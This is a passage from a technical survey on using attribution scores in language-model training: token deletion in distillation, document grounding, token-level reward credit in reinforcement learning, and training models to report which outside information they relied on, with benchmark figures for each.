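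The average gain on ordinary reasoning benchmarks, mostly school mathematics, was 1.1 to 2.5 points, depending on the model. This is similar to the one-point gain that Stacey and colleagues found for sentence pairs.

### Deleting misleading words from the prompt

Researchers can also use attribution scores to choose which words to delete from the training data, without constraining the scores. *Learning to Focus* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this while training small models to imitate a larger one. Guo, Yang and colleagues took problems that the large model solved and the small one didn't, and computed input gradients for both models. They counted a prompt token as misleading if the small model was much more sensitive to it than the large one and deleting it let both models answer correctly. The small model then learned to match the large model's output on the original prompts and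 on copies without the misleading tokens.

The average score on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% with ordinary imitation to 34.4% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, from 50.3% to 51.9% for one with 3 billion, and from 60.4% to 62.0% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. Also deleting misleading tokens from the partly written answers raised these averages to 34.7%, 53.2% and 62.5%.

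Masking the same number of random tokens lowered accuracy on two of the three benchmarks, so the choice of tokens mattered. Choosing tokens by their gradients also worked better than choosing those that were least predictable for the model. But the method used gradients only to find candidates and a deletion test to select which ones to use, so it did not depend on the assumption that a low score means low reliance.

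### Keeping answers tied to a document

Attribution training could naturally be used to make a model answer from a supplied document rather than from memory. Recent methods for doing this mostly reward the text of the answer, not its attribution scores. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025) uses fixed rules to reward answers to short questions about a given context. *GRACE* (2026) adds a separate model that grades whether the document supports each reasoning step.

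In the second case, rewarding only correct answers made a 1.7-billion-parameter model's reasoning less faithful, and one judge's score fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding the grader's rewards raised faithfulness, and F1 rose from 53.5% to 56.0% on one task and from 39.1% to 40.1% on the other. These rewards can tie an answer to a document without attribution scores.

An attention loss could easily fail to teach a model to answer from a document. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) describes tests where the document contained an altered answer. Even when the model ignored the document and answered from memory, an attention head focused on the altered answer. A loss that rewarded this head for attending to the right passage would already be near zero. Artificially increasing the attention on the answer could make the model use the document, so attention did affect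 the output. But where the head attended didn't show whether the model was using that answer.

### Attribution as a token weight in reinforcement learning

Recent training methods more often use attribution to decide how much credit each token of a response receives. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a question, and training makes the better ones more likely. GRPO, a widely used version, compares each response's reward with the group average and gives every token in the response the same credit. This is inefficient if only a few sentences made the response good.

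Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, divide the credit for open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice:

1. The model writes a group of responses. A judge, which is a frozen copy of the model from before training, decides whether each response meets a given criterion.
2. If the verdict is "True", a backward pass computes the gradient $g_t$ of its log-probability with respect to the embedding $e_t$ of each response token.
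3. The token's score is $b_t = g_t \cdot e_t$, which is Input×Gradient applied to the judge.
4. A softmax turns the scores into shares $\alpha_t$ that add up to 1, and each token gets the reward $r_t = \alpha_t r$, where $r$ is the reward for meeting the criterion.
5. Each token's credit is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response, compared with the average of these sums over all tokens in the group.

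Step 5 makes credit depend on position too. If three tokens have shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the response receives a reward of 1, their sums are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3. If the only other response has three tokens and receives a reward of 0, the average over all six tokens is 0.35. The last token of the rewarded response is then slightly below average, so training makes it less likely.

On a set of research questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.9 with this method, 65.9 with ordinary GRPO and 67.0 with a stronger existing method. On a medical benchmark, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 3.8 points higher with this method than with the stronger existing one.

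Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a reward model that grades each step of a solution. They define a token's influence as the change in the grade when a padding token replaces it. Measuring this directly takes one forward pass per token, so they estimate it for all tokens with one forward and one backward pass:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i}R \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing), \qquad r_i = R_s\left(1 + \eta\,\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}\right).$$

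Here $R$ is the reward model's output, $e_\varnothing$ is the embedding of the padding token, $R_s$ is the grade of the step and $\eta$ is 0.5. In a step with a grade of 0.8, a token with 60% of the total influence gets a reward of $0.8 \times 1.3 = 1.04$. The formula ignores the sign of the influence, so a token that lowered the grade of a good step also gets extra reward. A version that accounted for the sign did worse.

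Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0% on seven mathematics benchmarks when trained with GRPO and 53.8% with the new method. The average for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 26.4% to 35.8%. But plain GRPO used only the correctness of the final answer, and the new method also used grades for each step. In a step of 100 tokens, the shared grade contributes $100R_s$ to the total reward and attribution contributes only $0.5R_s$. Much of the gain could therefore come from grading the steps, and this comparison doesn't separate that effect from the effect of attribution.

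In both results, the scores describe how response tokens affect a judge or reward model, not how words in the prompt affect the model being trained, so neither result is evidence about explanation regularisation. Suppose one model relies on "Smith" and another on "dull", and both write "No, the plot drags". The judge receives the same text from both, so it gives the same scores and rewards. As with ordinary rewards, training can discourage the shortcut only through prompts where it leads to a worse answer.

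*GRAIL* (2026) computes attribution scores from the model being trained, by measuring how strongly each token affects the loss on the final answer. It then treats the resulting weights as fixed numbers, so no gradient passes through them. An explanation loss, by contrast, depends on that gradient. Token weights are therefore less exposed to Goodhart's law, but they can't directly teach a model which words to use.

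### Training a model to report what it relied on

Another approach measures a model's reliance on information by removing that information, and trains the model to report the result. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) call their version CREDIT. They give a model a quiz question along with outside information that points to an answer, such as a user's suggestion, and ask it to end with a line stating what it relied on.

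They then ask the question four more times without the suggestion. If the model gave the suggested answer originally but gives it at most once in these four, the suggestion counts as influential. If the model didn't give the suggested answer originally, or gives it at least three times without the suggestion, the suggestion counts as not influential. They discard the cases in between. For training, they rewrite the last line of the response to match the measurement, leave the model's reasoning and answer unchanged, and fine-tune the model on the corrected response.

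The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. Balanced accuracy averages the share of influential suggestions the model reports and the share of other suggestions it leaves out, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions omitted | Other suggestions wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.49 | 100% | 1% |
| Instruction explaining the removal test | 0.51 | 96% | 3% |
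| Training to admit influence in the reasoning | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| CREDIT with shuffled labels | 0.50 | 78% | 22% |
| CREDIT | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |

The shuffled labels play the same role as random rationales. They show that the gain comes from the measurements, not from practice at writing the line. Three other models scored between 0.85 and 0.90. On a larger test set, eleven leading models without this training scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

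A simple rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree also scores well (0.76 to 0.89), because models rarely give the wrong suggested answer without the suggestion. On a harder test that uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, the rule is no better than guessing, while CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77.

The skill transfers only partly to types of input not used in training. Training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. Balanced accuracy also rose by 0.24 for answers hidden in a question's metadata, but by only 0.01 for notes in the system prompt, where developers put their instructions. Training on user suggestions alone lowered accuracy on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model had learned to name either a user suggestion or nothing.

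CREDIT trains a model to report its reliance but does not train the reliance itself. When the suggestion was wrong, Qwen3-8B answered 59% of questions correctly before training and 57% after, so it remained about as easy to mislead. Zhou and colleagues state that their method makes influence visible without reducing it, and they leave combining it with methods that reduce influence for future work.

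Like occlusion, the measurement can miss the influence of two sources when either alone is enough to produce the answer. It also treats a whole suggestion or passage as one unit, so it can't show whether the model relied on the word "Smith" within a review.
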